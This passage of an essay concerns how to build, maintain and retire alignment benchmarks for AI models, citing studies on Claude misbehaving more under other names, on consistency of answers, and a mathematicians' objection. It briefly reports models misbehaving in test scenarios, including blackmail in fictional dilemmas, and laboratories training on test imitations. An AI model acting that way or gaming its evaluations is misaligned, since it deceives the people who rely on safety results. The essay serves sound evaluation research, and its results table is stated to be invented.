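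Small details of a safety test can have similar effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. If a company builds a product on Claude and renames it, the model could therefore behave worse than it did in the benchmark. Organisers can guard against this by varying names, tools and instructions, and reporting the worst result alongside the average.

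### Best-case and consistent performance

A model's answers vary from run to run, even with the same set-up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google based the questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants.

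Most of the additional failures under the stricter rule must come from questions the models answer correctly only some of the time, because a model that always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest would have scored about the same under either rule. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because the researchers built the exam from known mistakes, its scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

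Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Safety depends mostly on the worst performance, because an attacker can keep trying. A safety benchmark should therefore count a dangerous request as refused only if the model refuses every repeat and rewording of it. The organiser has to fix and publish the number of repeats, since more repeats will lower every score.

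### The mathematicians' objection

In September 2026, Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The declaration opposes AI companies' use of famous mathematical problems as a benchmark. It appeared about a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

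The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. AI systems can produce the solution without that process, and companies often announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that true statements will accumulate faster than people can understand them.

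*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies from two other mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that computer-checked machine proofs would add to their tools in the same way. Nguyen adds that if a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the goal, but says that universities and journals rewarded the number of papers long before AI arrived.

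Nguyen's defence works better for mathematics than for alignment. A correct proof is worth having even if nobody understands it yet, because others can build on the result. A low rate of blackmail in fictional dilemmas, by contrast, matters only as evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and training on imitations of the test weakens that evidence.

Shared benchmarks let outsiders check a laboratory's claims, much as early robot contests replaced carefully chosen videos. Ren and colleagues needed to compare dozens of models on the same tests to discover that many safety benchmarks tracked capability. ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up likewise let readers put OpenAI's perfect score in context. These benefits justify keeping shared benchmarks, but they don't justify laboratories training on imitations of them, which an organiser can do a good deal to detect.

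### Maintaining and retiring a benchmark

A standing benchmark for alignment needs four things:

1. *A fixed core.* Unlike RoboCup's rules, which change every year, one set of cases stays the same for as long as the benchmark lasts, with one set-up and scoring rule. The organiser should also publish how closely core scores track general capability.
2. *Fresh hidden cases each round.* People who did not write the core produce new cases after entries close. Backdoor detectors often failed on another round's models, so these cases should differ in kind and not just in wording.
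3. *An independent audit.* A separate group looks for the same failures by its own methods, and for related failures that the benchmark leaves out. Its methods should change between rounds, and nobody should use its score to choose between training methods.
4. *A condition for retirement.* The organiser states before the first round what result would end the benchmark.

When a contest is repeated with new cases, as in successive red-teaming rounds, the new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the organiser should also run the previous winner on them. If last year's winner scored 90% on the old cases and scores 80% on the new ones, an entry that scores 92% on the new cases is 12 points better than that winner, not 2.

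The test questions are harder to keep secret than they were for backdoor detectors, which teams handed over in sealed files. Companies rarely hand over their best models, so the organiser has to send the questions to the company's own computers. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions, but the organiser should assume that some of the core set will leak and use the fresh cases to detect leaks.

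Invented results for the best entry in each of three rounds, with the fresh cases adjusted for difficulty, show how the parts work together:

| Share of cases with good behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| Fresh hidden cases | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Independent audit | 60% | 69% | 69% |

All three measures rose in round 2, so the models probably improved. In round 3 only the core rose noticeably, which suggests that laboratories had learned the core cases. With 500 cases in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between the core and the fresh cases, and here the gap is 15 points.

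A reasonable rule would be to retire the core when its score rises at least 5 points more than both of the other measures, or when several entries score too close to perfect to separate. Scores can approach perfect quickly. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, and the first perfect score came eight months later. Organizers could also retire the core if its scores begin to track capability as closely as ordinary ability tests do, since larger models would then probably improve without the contest.

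The organiser should set these numbers in advance and let someone outside the competing laboratories apply them. A company at the top of a ranking will want to keep the ranking in use, and so may an organiser whose funding depends on it. The organiser can still publish retired cases as a minimum check for new models. A model that fails one has a known fault, even though passing no longer proves much.
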